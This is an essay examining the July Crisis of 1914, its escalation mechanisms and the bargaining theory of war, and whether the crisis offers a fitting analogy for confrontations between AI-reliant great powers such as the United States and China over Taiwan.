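# July 1914 and crises between AI-armed great powers: where the analogy breaks down

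## The July Crisis and the analogy drawn from it

The July Crisis was the confrontation between Europe's great powers that led to the First World War. It began on 28 June 1914, when Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. It ended 37 days later, on 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. By then a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and its small neighbour Serbia had drawn in all five great powers. Millions died in the war, and the emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their thrones.

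Politicians and scholars have used the crisis as a warning ever since, and lately they have applied it to states that depend on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-empowered power is a major state whose armed forces, intelligence services and economy rely on advanced AI. Today these are chiefly the United States and China. The comparison concerns crises in which a small incident in a disputed place leads two such states to respond to each other until they are close to fighting. Taiwan is the usual example.

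### Thirty-seven days

The five powers stood in two camps. Germany and Austria-Hungary had a firm alliance (Italy belonged to it too, but stayed neutral in 1914). The other camp was looser. France and Russia were allied, but Britain had only settled its colonial disputes with them, without promising to fight for either.

Perhaps a dozen men made the main decisions. For Austria-Hungary, they were Emperor Franz Joseph, his foreign minister Leopold von Berchtold, the army chief Conrad von Hötzendorf and the Hungarian prime minister István Tisza. For Germany, they were Kaiser Wilhelm II, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and the army chief Helmuth von Moltke. Tsar Nicholas II and his foreign minister Sergei Sazonov decided for Russia, President Raymond Poincaré and his ministers for France, and the foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey and a divided cabinet for Britain.

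Annika Mombauer, a historian at the Open University, writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that the first three and a half weeks were almost entirely a matter for the governments in Vienna and Berlin. On 5 July, a week after the murder, an Austrian envoy reached Berlin to ask what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia. Wilhelm promised full support, even if war with Russia followed, and advised against delay. Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the promise, which historians call the "blank cheque", the next day. On 7 July the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed, with only Tisza dissenting, to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands that it was almost certain to refuse. They then waited, because many of their soldiers were at home on harvest leave and Poincaré was about to visit St Petersburg, where he and the Tsar could have worked out a joint response in person.

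At 6 p.m. on 23 July, when Poincaré was leaving Russia by sea, the Austrian minister in Belgrade handed over the ultimatum, which gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. The minister had orders to break off relations whatever the answer, and he did so on 25 July, although the Serbian government had accepted almost every demand. Early on 26 July Russia began preliminary military measures. Grey twice proposed a conference. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and began to shell Belgrade.

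From there the intervals shrank to a day or two. On 30 July Nicholas approved general mobilisation, which meant calling up reserves and moving armies to the frontier by fixed railway timetable. He had given the same order the day before but cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war. But the German war plan sent most of the army west, through neutral countries, to beat Russia's ally France first. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August, and Britain went to war the same day.

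The crisis lasted 37 days, but that figure overstates the time diplomats had to resolve it. Austria-Hungary and Germany spent 25 of those days deliberating in private. Sazonov, Poincaré and Grey had the remaining twelve, and Poincaré was at sea for the first six.

### Pre-emption, prevention and crisis stability

Much argument about 1914 depends on the distinction between two kinds of war that are easy to confuse. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes first because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. The textbook case is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army to the border, Israeli leaders feared an attack, and Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack, but a war counts as pre-emptive because of what the state that strikes first believes.

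A state starts a preventive war because it expects its enemy to be stronger later, even if it does not fear an imminent attack. On 7 July, Berchtold told his colleagues that the logical course was "to get in advance of our foes" and, by a reckoning with Serbia, halt a development that Austria-Hungary would not be able to halt afterwards. Germany's generals reasoned the same way about Russia, whose army and railways were growing.

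Crisis stability is high when neither side gains by striking first, and in Europe in 1914 it was low. Prussia had defeated France in 1870–71 by using railways to mass its army at the frontier before the French were ready, and general staffs had since planned on the assumption that whoever mobilised late would lose. Under that assumption, even a careful general who does not want war has a reason to mobilise quickly.

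### From Kennedy to Taiwan

The most famous use of the analogy dates from October 1962, when American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the war of 1914 opened. His brother Robert, then attorney general, recalled in a memoir that the president did not want anyone to write a similar book about the missiles of October. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his study of the Cuban crisis, writes in the Quartz essay *Could World War III be coming?* that Kennedy liked to ask colleagues what had caused the First World War and then quote Bethmann Hollweg's reply, "Ah, if we only knew." According to Allison, Kennedy changed what he was inclined to do at several points in the crisis to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914.

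The story that Tuchman's *The Guns of August* influenced Kennedy during the missile crisis is probably true in outline, though it rests heavily on the memories of men who admired him. Tuchman deliberately left Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia out of the book. Kennedy therefore went into the crisis with an account of 1914 in which governments lost control of their war plans, and which left out the one government that had decided on a war in advance.

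A paper from the French Ministry of Defence traces the comparison between China and pre-war Germany to the mid-1990s, when China began to replace Japan as the Asian country that most worried Americans. Liberal critics replied that trade would prevent a quick return to great wars, and few people wanted to hear about challengers while the United States looked unrivalled. The comparison returned as China kept growing and the United States seemed to lose momentum.

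The centenary in 2014 then produced much more writing on the analogy, much of it sceptical. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (2014), in *Inevitability and War*, started from the toll of some 20 million dead. In a column reprinted by BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, he rejected two popular explanations of the war. He argued that it was not purely an accident, because Austria-Hungary went to war deliberately, and that the naval arms race did not cause it, because Britain had won that race by 1912. He also thought that nuclear weapons set the present apart, because they show leaders beforehand how much destruction a war would cause. A centenary volume from Harvard's Belfer Center found at least as many differences as similarities, and stressed that many of the ideas that made war attractive to the men of 1914 had gone. Another centenary book, reviewed by the Lowy Institute, an Australian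 think tank, dismissed the equation of China in 2014 with Germany in 1914 as "neither precise nor helpful".

Allison was slightly more worried. In *2014* (2014), published in The National Interest on New Year's Day, he predicted that the year would "almost certainly not" bring a great war, but warned that people who call war inconceivable are describing the limits of their own minds. In the later essay he listed seven similarities and seven differences between 1914 and 2014, and concluded that war between the United States and China within a decade was more likely than he had thought, though still unlikely.

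His test case was a clash between Chinese and Japanese ships or aircraft over disputed islands in the East China Sea, which would draw in the United States through its treaty with Japan. Taiwan has since replaced those islands as the test case. Taiwan governs itself, but the People's Republic of China claims it. The United States arms Taiwan but leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. Nye (2021) sketched a possible crisis in which China tries coercion short of invasion, by blockading Taiwan or seizing one of its offshore islands. Ships or aircraft collide and people die. The United States then freezes Chinese assets or invokes its Trading with the Enemy Act, and the two countries go to war.

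The sequence here resembles that of 1914, with each government answering the last move and thinking its own reply moderate. Taiwan is less like Serbia. Austria-Hungary wanted to break Serbia's power but did not claim it as a lost province, whereas Beijing sees Taiwan as a matter of reunification, which leaves less to bargain over. Nye himself concluded that leaders should learn from 1914 to be wary of sleepwalking, but that it offers no solution for Taiwan.

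### Westad's case

The fullest recent argument for the likeness between today and 1914 comes from Odd Arne Westad, a historian of China and the Cold War at Yale. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *Sleepwalking Toward War*, Westad (2024) asked whether America and China would heed the warnings of the last century's catastrophe. He wrote his 2026 book, *The Coming Storm*, out of "sheer irritation" with talk of a new cold war, he says in a Stimson Center interview (*Arne Westad*, 2026). The Cold War had two blocs with rival economic systems and ideologies that drove much of what they did. Today several great powers compete inside one market economy, as they did before 1914.

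Westad then matches today's powers to those of 1914. He compares the United States to Britain, a former hegemon whose citizens feel that the order it built no longer benefits them enough. China is like imperial Germany, not Hitler's, because it industrialised within a generation and expects to lead its region. Russia is like Austria-Hungary, the declining neighbour to which the rising power has tied itself. Westad blames Germany's tie to Austria-Hungary for the war more than any German aim. He worries most about Taiwan, the Korean peninsula and the South China Sea, where he thinks China's leaders will be strongly tempted to use force whenever they believe they can do so without a great-power war. Berchtold's circle took that risk in 1914, hoping to keep its war with Serbia local.

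Peter Slezkine, who conducted the interview, objected that the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and the fighting between India and Pakistan, had stayed remarkably separate, with friends and allies keeping their distance. Westad replied that the Balkan Wars and the Boer War had also looked regional, until they helped create the climate for a larger war. His reply shows that contained wars are no proof of safety, but it also means that neither their spread nor their containment would count as evidence against his view.

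Other parts of the case are weaker than they look. In the book's introduction, published online by Macmillan as *Warnings from History*, Westad reports that two in five Americans think war with China likely within five years, and that three quarters of Germans and French view China unfavourably. He calls these numbers much higher than the level of mutual suspicion before 1914, but scientific opinion surveys began only in the 1930s, so there are no comparable figures for Europeans before the war. The Lowy Institute review *In the mirror of the future* defends the book's broad approach by saying that Westad offers "parallels, not comparisons". That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves open which features of 1914 led to war and whether those features have returned.

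Westad's argument about personalities is stronger. In *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'* (Feinberg, Westad and Patja, 2026), an interview with the law and security site Lawfare, he worries about personalised rule because several of the men of 1914 could not pull back when it was in their interest to do so. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?* summarises another interview, in which he says that trade did not restrain leaders in 1914 and might not now. He also sees an advantage that Grey's generation lacked, since leaders now have international institutions and a large network of American alliances, if they choose to use them.

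In November 2026 James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interviewed Westad for a podcast, Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?* (2026). Asked why he had not chosen 1939 for the comparison, Westad answered that the 1930s followed a cataclysmic war and a global depression, and that the present has had neither. Lindsay's summary, Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (2026), gives Westad's chief lesson as ending small conflicts before they grow. Lindsay writes that this lesson may have more force now that information travels instantly and AI "increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach", but he gives no example of such a decision. A review of the book, The Straits Times' *A third world war is plausible. Here’s how to avoid one*, makes the more definite claim that railways had cut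 the time for diplomacy in 1914 to a minimum, and that nuclear weapons and AI could cut it from weeks to minutes.

Such warnings carry their own risk. Medcalf (2014), writing on maritime disputes in Asia, quotes Nye's remark that analogies are useful for precaution and "become dangerous when they convey a sense of historical inevitability". The leaders of 1914 are an example. Mombauer finds that all the great-power governments believed a major war was coming sooner or later, and partly attributes their readiness to gamble to that belief. Westad calls his book "a warning, not a prophecy". He recalls that *Foreign Affairs* illustrated his essay with a portrait of Xi Jinping turning by stages into Wilhelm II, a comparison he had not made. The portrait went down, he says, "like a ton of lead in China".

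### How to test an analogy

The Harvard historian Ernest May spent much of his career studying how governments misuse the past. One of his examples was Vietnam. Some American officials saw the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, as another Hitler, so any compromise with him looked to them like the Munich agreement of 1938 (Dnes.bg, *Обречени ли са Америка и Китай да повторят историята?*, a Bulgarian retelling of a *Foreign Affairs* review). May still wanted leaders to use analogies, but to find criteria for a choice, not the choice itself.

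May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt turned this into a procedure in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials should first sort their view of the present situation into what is known, unclear and presumed. They should then list the likenesses and differences for each analogy that comes to mind. Allison took his fourteen points from the classroom version, in which May told students to write the analogy at the top of a sheet, draw a line down the middle and list at least three likenesses and three differences on either side.

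The two-column sheet leaves out what is unclear or presumed, which is a serious gap when the subject is AI. None of the fourteen points in Allison's 2014 essay concerned AI, understandably given its date. The closest was his worry that sudden advances in space and cyberspace could bring back the crisis instability of 1914. A current sheet needs a third column for the unclear and the presumed. Much belongs there, starting with the fact that no two states that rely on advanced AI have yet been through a crisis on the scale of July 1914.

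The differences also need weighing, since a difference matters only if it touches something that helped cause the war. The kings and emperors of 1914 were cousins and today's presidents are not, but that probably changes little. It matters a lot that an ocean separates the United States from China, while Germany shared land borders with France and Russia, because adjacent armies gave generals their reason to hurry. Differences can also go out of date. Allison counted it as a difference that no rational Chinese planner could offer a plan to defeat American forces, even in East Asia. Twelve years later, Lindsay wrote of China's "massive conventional and nuclear weapons buildup".

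### Grey's conference

Sir Edward Grey had his own analogy in July 1914, the Balkan crisis of 1912 and 1913. The Balkan states had fought first the Ottoman Empire and then one another, and Austria-Hungary had come close to war over Serbia's conquests near the Adriatic. Grey brought the great powers' ambassadors together in London, and the powers stayed at peace. He came away believing that a conference could settle such quarrels and that moderate men in Berlin would hold Vienna back. *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (RealClearWorld, 2026) quotes the recollection in his memoirs that in early 1914 "the international sky seemed clearer than it had been".

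After the assassination in Sarajevo, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw the danger almost at once but did very little about it for more than three weeks, apparently because he expected a conference to work as it had before. He proposed one after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia. In 1915 he was still telling a friend that a conference would have settled the matter in a fortnight.

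May's method of listing likenesses, differences and unknowns on a sheet of paper would have helped Grey. Austria-Hungary and Serbia were again the antagonists, with the same powers behind them, but the differences from the Balkan crises were more serious than he allowed. Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed a war with Serbia, was dead, and his murder gave Conrad the excuse he had long wanted. Vienna had also learned from those crises that an ultimatum could work, because Serbia had obeyed one in October 1913 and left Albanian territory. Most important, Grey did not know what Wilhelm had promised on 5 July, and his whole plan depended on Germany's willingness to restrain its ally. The Austro-Hungarian ministers wanted to avoid a conference, since most of them had already agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless.

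Historians disagree about how much harm this did. Christopher Clark thinks Grey had accepted as early as 8 July that a European war was nearly certain. If so, resignation would explain his inaction without any analogy. Thomas Otte credits Grey with real leadership but thinks he could not sway the other governments. Mombauer stresses that the cabinet was divided and calls it unfair to count Grey's hesitation as a cause of the war.

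Grey's attitude to Russia is harder to excuse. He concentrated on stopping armies from fighting and paid little attention to their mobilising. Gordon Martel, another historian of the crisis, holds that Grey and his senior official Arthur Nicolson tacitly encouraged Russia to mobilise so that the dispute would involve all the powers and force them to mediate. If so, Grey was using Russian mobilisation to bring about negotiations, while Germany's generals took it as their signal for war.

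## How the crisis of 1914 escalated

If Grey did encourage Russia to mobilise, he helped to bring on a war he was trying to prevent. Many people have understood the whole crisis in a similar way, as an inadvertent war that came about because leaders started processes they could not stop. David Lloyd George, Grey's cabinet colleague and later prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that the nations "slithered over the brink". The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed railway timetables. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, wrote of a "doomsday machine", part political and part military.

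The historian Holger Herwig rejects this view in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (2011). In a study he had edited with Richard Hamilton, eleven scholars examined how each power went to war and found that in every capital the few people who decided on war knew it might spread. Wilhelm and Nicholas both said no during the crisis, but their advisers then persuaded them to change their minds.

Herwig's view seems closer to the truth, though more so for some parts of the story than for others. An escalation mechanism is a process by which a limited dispute turns into a larger war. Writers on 1914 describe at least seven, which are compatible with one another, and several worked at once. The documents often show whether leaders reasoned in a particular way. We can only guess whether the crisis would have ended differently if they had reasoned otherwise, though some guesses have much better support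 than others.

### The mobilisation race

One state calls up its reserves because it fears mobilizing too slowly, and its rival does the same for the same reason. Each now has a larger army near the other's border than it had a week before, which gives the other more reason to expect an attack. Eventually one of them strikes first to avoid being the slower.

European armies in 1914 consisted largely of trained civilians, and could multiply their strength in two weeks by recalling them. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet at the end of July that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every 24 hours of delay. His Russian counterpart, Nikolai Yanushkevich, warned Sazonov that Russia might lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword".

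The political scientist Stephen Van Evera collected dozens of such remarks in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984). He traced them to a belief, widespread in Europe's armies, that attackers held the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways increasingly favoured defenders. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander-in-chief, even thought he could prove by arithmetic that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch overlooked that the defenders would be lying behind cover. The mistake affected diplomacy as well as tactics, because easy conquest would turn a rival's two-day lead from a nuisance into a possibly fatal threat.

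Fear of delay produces a race only if a state thinks that it or a rival can get ahead unseen. Russian officers remembered that in 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia, on Russia's border, without their noticing. Sazonov apparently believed that Russia could mobilise in secret too. The German ambassador stunned the Russian foreign ministry when he arrived with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

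Governments spotted most of their rivals' secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. Van Evera therefore puts the longest possible lead at two to four days. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Leaders thought a lead of one to three days was worth having, so they had a reason to hurry, but Van Evera calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure".

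The military pressure to move quickly may not have been decisive in 1914. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first. Leaders also waited when they had a strong political reason to. The French government kept its troops ten kilometres behind the frontier, despite Joffre's warning, to show Britain that France was not the aggressor.

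The American historian Marc Trachtenberg went further in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that Russia's leaders fully understood that general mobilisation would probably mean war with Germany. Sazonov won the Tsar's consent on 30 July by telling him that war was already unavoidable. If Trachtenberg is right, Russia mobilised because its leaders had concluded that war was coming, not as a precaution that led to war by accident.

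Pre-emptive wars are also rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He counted only wars, so his figures leave out mobilisation races that ended peacefully. There may have been many of these, but that would be a reason to worry less about such races.

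Van Evera's argument rests on a wider theory that wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon compared this theory with the record of European wars in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) and found the support "decidedly mixed". Consistent with the theory, states that share a border have fought much more often than states that don't, and the major powers have been at peace with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons.

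### Preventive-war reasoning

Leaders who expect a rival to overtake their state have less reason to settle a crisis and may see it as an opportunity to fight.

German officials repeatedly recorded their fear that Germany would be unable to defeat Russia within a few years. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign office, told one of his ambassadors on 18 July that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany "by the number of her soldiers". He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany ought not to shirk a conflict that offered itself. Moltke had told Jagow in May that he did not see how Germany could win once Russia had completed its army programme. During the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

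Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s persuaded many historians that Germany was chiefly to blame for the war, stressed a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke told Wilhelm that war was unavoidable and had better come soon. Fischer claimed that Bethmann Hollweg then saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. Trachtenberg checked the document Fischer cited and reports in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) that in it Bethmann Hollweg calls the armed services' new proposals "entirely unfeasible" and forbids them to run a press campaign. This weakens Fischer's case that Germany had plotted the war since 1912, but Trachtenberg agrees with him that the war of 1914 was preventive for Germany.

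Trachtenberg also finds similar thinking in Russia and France. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who replied to him in the forum, think the resemblance is superficial. Copeland thinks France and Russia mobilised because they expected a war within days, whereas Germany wanted to fight before a decline that was still years away. Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence indicating that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange, answers that German fears do not look unreasonable to a student of international relations, even if better policies were available.

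Some Germans thought instead that their country's position was improving. A week before the assassination, the banker Max Warburg told Wilhelm that Germany became stronger with every year of peace. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes thought that three or four peaceful years would make Germany the economic master of Europe. They were probably right about the economy, but the generals were concerned with the number of Russian soldiers and railway lines.

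### Misread intentions and strength

A government expects its opponent to back down, or to be easy to beat, so it makes a demand or takes a risk it would otherwise avoid. By the time it learns it was wrong, it has already committed itself.

Germany's leaders misread both Britain and Belgium. In February 1914 Jagow predicted that the British would think carefully before they played "France's guardian angel". During the crisis Moltke hoped that even Belgium might come to an understanding with the German army about to cross it. Van Evera connects both guesses to a common German belief that weaker states join the strongest side, when more often they combine against it.

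On 29 July Grey privately warned the German ambassador that Britain might not be able to stand aside if Germany and France went to war. The ambassador's report reached Berlin that evening, and before dawn Bethmann Hollweg was urging Vienna to accept mediation. But Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that every hour of delay made matters worse and that they should mobilise. The next day, news of Russia's general mobilisation ended Bethmann Hollweg's push for mediation.

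Bethmann Hollweg's overnight change is good evidence that the mistake mattered. As Mombauer says, nobody can know whether an earlier warning would have kept the peace. Grey withheld one partly because his cabinet was divided and partly because he feared that a firm promise of support would make France and Russia more willing to fight.

The answer also depends on what Germany's leaders wanted. In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), the American political scientist Jack Levy tried to rank the possible outcomes as each government saw them. He concluded that Germany's leaders most wanted a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia. They would accept a continental war against Russia and France, but they wanted to avoid a war that included Britain. If they had those preferences, misjudging Britain's intentions could easily have changed their decision. Copeland thinks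 they preferred the continental war to the local one, because it might be their last good chance to beat Russia. If so, knowing Britain's intentions sooner would have changed less.

Governments also misjudged military strength. Austria-Hungary had planned to punish Serbia quickly, but the Serbian army drove the invading troops out twice before the end of 1914.

### Backing an ally

A great power promises to support an ally because it wants to keep the ally or frighten a rival. The ally feels safe and takes a harder line, and the great power must then fight or break its promise.

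The alliance treaties did not make the war spread automatically, though people often say they did. Germany had to help Austria-Hungary only against an unprovoked attack, as Herwig points out, and Italy used that condition to stay out. Only the alliance between France and Russia was unambiguous, requiring each to mobilise if a member of the opposing alliance did.

Support that governments offered beyond their obligations mattered more. Wilhelm promised to back Austria-Hungary more than two weeks before anyone in Berlin saw the text of the ultimatum. Dominic Lieven, a historian of imperial Russia quoted by Mombauer in 1914-1918-online, calls this promise "the single most decisive moment in Europe's descent into war". Germany also went along willingly. During earlier confrontations with France over Morocco, its leaders had been unsure that Austria-Hungary would fight. They welcomed a crisis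 in the Balkans partly because their ally was certain to take part.

France and Russia also promised each other to stand firm during Poincaré's visit to St Petersburg. Christopher Clark observes that they seem not to have discussed what Austria-Hungary might legitimately demand after the murder of its heir. The prospect of Russian help greatly relieved the Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, and some historians think it stiffened his reply to the ultimatum. He could hardly have accepted every demand in any case, because an Austrian investigation might have shown that his government had known something about the plot beforehand.

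Before 1914, alliances had generally restrained war, because a government that wanted support had to consult its ally, which could refuse. In July 1914, neither Berlin nor Paris attached serious conditions to its support. The evidence that alliances escalated the crisis in this way is strong, as long as the support is understood as a decision rather than a legal duty.

### War plans that narrowed the political choice

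A general staff prepares one detailed plan for a large war. In a crisis, the politicians ask for a smaller option and learn that none exists, or that attempting it would ruin the large plan. They must then choose between going further than they want and doing nothing.

Sazonov wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, in four military districts, as a warning that would not threaten Germany. The generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the timetable for a general one, leaving Russia unable to mobilise properly against Germany if it joined the war.

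Other armies could mobilise and then wait behind their borders while the diplomats talked, but the German army could not. In 1913 its staff had stopped updating the plan for a war against Russia alone, which left only the plan to attack France first. That plan required capturing the Belgian railway junction at Liège with its bridges and tunnels intact, which Moltke thought was possible only if his troops surprised the Belgians at the very start. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have learned of the plan to seize Liège only on 31 July.

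Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Herwig calls this argument specious because it gets the order of events wrong. Generals had been asking for mobilisation and war for years, Conrad almost constantly, but without result until the politicians decided to fight. Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures overwhelmed diplomacy in the last days, since little diplomacy was taking place. He finds it astonishing how little thought the continental governments gave to the possible terms of a settlement. He also argues that states make concessions in a crisis because they are afraid of war, so one cannot separate moves towards the brink from the search for a way out.

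Taylor's critics are more convincing on whether there would be a war, but his argument holds up better on which war it would be. Austria-Hungary's quarrel was with Serbia, but the German plan turned it into an attack on France and Belgium, and the attack on Belgium gave Grey the reason he needed to bring a reluctant cabinet into the war. When Wilhelm tried on 1 August to send the whole army east, Moltke told him it was impossible. A government with a workable eastern plan might have fought a smaller war.

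### An underestimated cost of war

Leaders expect a war to be short and to do little damage, so they accept a risk of war that they would refuse if they knew how destructive it would be.

There is plenty of evidence of optimism about how a war would go. Wilhelm told departing soldiers that they would be home before the leaves fell. According to the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. In France, the deputy Émile Driant wrote in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Grey told the House of Commons on 3 August that Britain would "suffer but little more" if it fought than if it stood aside.

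But many people foresaw catastrophe. Moltke's uncle, who had beaten France in 1870, warned the German parliament in 1890 that the next European war might last seven years or thirty. Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder, predicted in the late 1890s that modern rifles would force armies into trenches and that famine and revolution would follow. Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister on 5 August, told his colleagues to prepare for at least three years. Grey is supposed to have said at dusk on 3 August that the lamps were going out all over Europe.

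Moltke himself told Wilhelm in 1905 that a war with France would be a long and wearisome struggle, and on 29 July 1914 he wrote to Bethmann Hollweg that the coming war would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. Keir Lieber uses such evidence in *The New History of World War I* (2007) to argue that Germany's military leaders expected a long war, knew how hard it would be to attack, and chose war anyway. If he is right, the leaders who matter most to Van Evera's theory of a cult of the offensive did not believe in it. But Lieber's argument does not account for all the optimistic remarks, and some officers may have said different things to different audiences.

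Herwig reconciles the evidence by arguing that most staff planners assumed a short war partly because they feared a long one. They did not know whether millions of men taken from farms and factories would endure it or rebel. He also finds that ministers did not discuss what the war would cost or how their economies would cope. That goes slightly too far for Britain, where the governor of the Bank of England told Lloyd George on 1 August that the City of London was totally opposed to intervention. On the whole, the men of 1914 knew that the consequences might be terrible. Falkenhayn said on 4 August that even if Germany went under, "still it was beautiful". But they thought that losing great-power status would be worse, and they spent little time comparing the two.

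### A trigger outside any great power's control

Someone who is not under any great power's command commits a violent act. One great power feels it must respond, its response threatens another, and a crisis begins that none of them had planned.

The assassination was clearly a trigger of this kind. Officers of the Black Hand, a secret society, had helped arm the plotters without the Serbian government's approval. Chance also played a part. The first bomb bounced off the archduke's car, and Princip got his shot only because nobody had told the leading driver about a change of route. The murder's role in causing the war is much less clear, since Conrad had long wanted to fight Serbia and Vienna took more than three weeks to act.

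Triggers had also been common before 1914. The great powers had come through two crises over Morocco, one over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia and several during the Balkan Wars without going to war with one another. *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), by Levy and the historian William Mulligan, compares the July Crisis with these earlier crises. Long-standing conditions such as the alliances and the arms race cannot by themselves explain why war came in 1914, because they were present in the earlier crises too.

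By July 1914, the Balkan Wars had nearly doubled Serbia's territory and raised its population from 3 million to 4.5 million, so Austria-Hungary thought its own position was slipping. Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909 and did not want to do so again. Germany, which had not been willing to fight over Serbia's gains in 1912 and 1913, now encouraged Austria-Hungary to act quickly. Mombauer argues that earlier crises ended peacefully because the governments involved wanted them to, and that in July 1914 some did not consider war the worst possible outcome.

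The murder may still have been necessary for the war. It ended Franz Ferdinand's opposition to war with Serbia and gave Austria-Hungary a grievance that other governments at first respected. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has argued that without it there might have been no great war, since conditions could have shifted again within a few years. That is possible but cannot be tested.

### Why the powers did not settle

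All seven mechanisms raise a question that economists and political scientists have asked about war in general. Why do two states not avoid the destruction by agreeing in advance on roughly what the war would have given them?

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the bargaining model of war, the standard explanation of why states fight. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

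Suppose they agree to give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is larger than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − b, which means x is smaller than p + b. Any split that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both. This range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever there are losses from fighting. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the losses from fighting are 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, both sides should prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75.

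Private information is one of Fearon's two main explanations for how rational governments could still end up fighting. Each government knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and each has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. If B wrongly believes that A has only a 40 per cent chance of winning, it may offer A a share of 0.35, which A will refuse. Germany's uncertainty about Britain was a problem of this kind, although Grey was concealing indecision more than strength.

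The other difficulty is that a state may be unable to make a promise that its opponent can trust. If the numbers are the same but A's chance of winning will fall to 30 per cent in three years, B could offer A a generous share today, but nothing would stop B from reopening the question later. A could then hope for at most 0.3 + 0.15, or 0.45. It can get 0.5 by fighting now, so it fights. This is the reasoning behind preventive war, and it applies even if there is no misunderstanding and B has no aggressive intentions.

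An advantage in moving first causes a similar problem. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and only 0.45 if B did. A will not accept less than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B will not concede more than 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, so no split satisfies both. In general, no split is acceptable to both sides when the advantage of striking first exceeds a + b, the combined cost of war. Few states have faced an advantage that large, which fits Reiter's small count. Underestimating a and b makes the range of acceptable splits look narrower than it is, so the cult of the offensive and the belief in a short war were dangerous in combination.

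On this model, problems of trust seem to have done more damage in July 1914 than problems of information. Vienna thought Serbia had broken its 1909 promise to live with Austria-Hungary as a good neighbour, and did not want another promise. Russia could not have credibly promised Germany that it would never use the army it was building. A possible settlement existed. On 28 July Kaiser Wilhelm suggested that Austrian troops stop in Belgrade and hold it until Serbia carried out its promises, and Grey proposed something similar the next day. But Bethmann Hollweg passed on the Kaiser's idea late and in a weakened form, and Vienna ignored it.

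The model treats each state as one person who weighs costs that he will bear himself, but in 1914 about a dozen men made the decisions and millions of others bore the costs. The model also accounts poorly for honour. Distrust of Serbian promises only partly explains the Austro-Hungarian ministers' contempt for a purely diplomatic success.

### Which mechanisms have the best support

Preventive-war reasoning has the strongest support of the seven. German leaders put it in writing before, during and after the crisis, and historians who disagree on most other questions accept that it influenced those leaders. Backing an ally has the second-strongest support. Germany's promise of 5 July and its effect are both documented. Two days later, ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war that they would hardly have risked without Germany.

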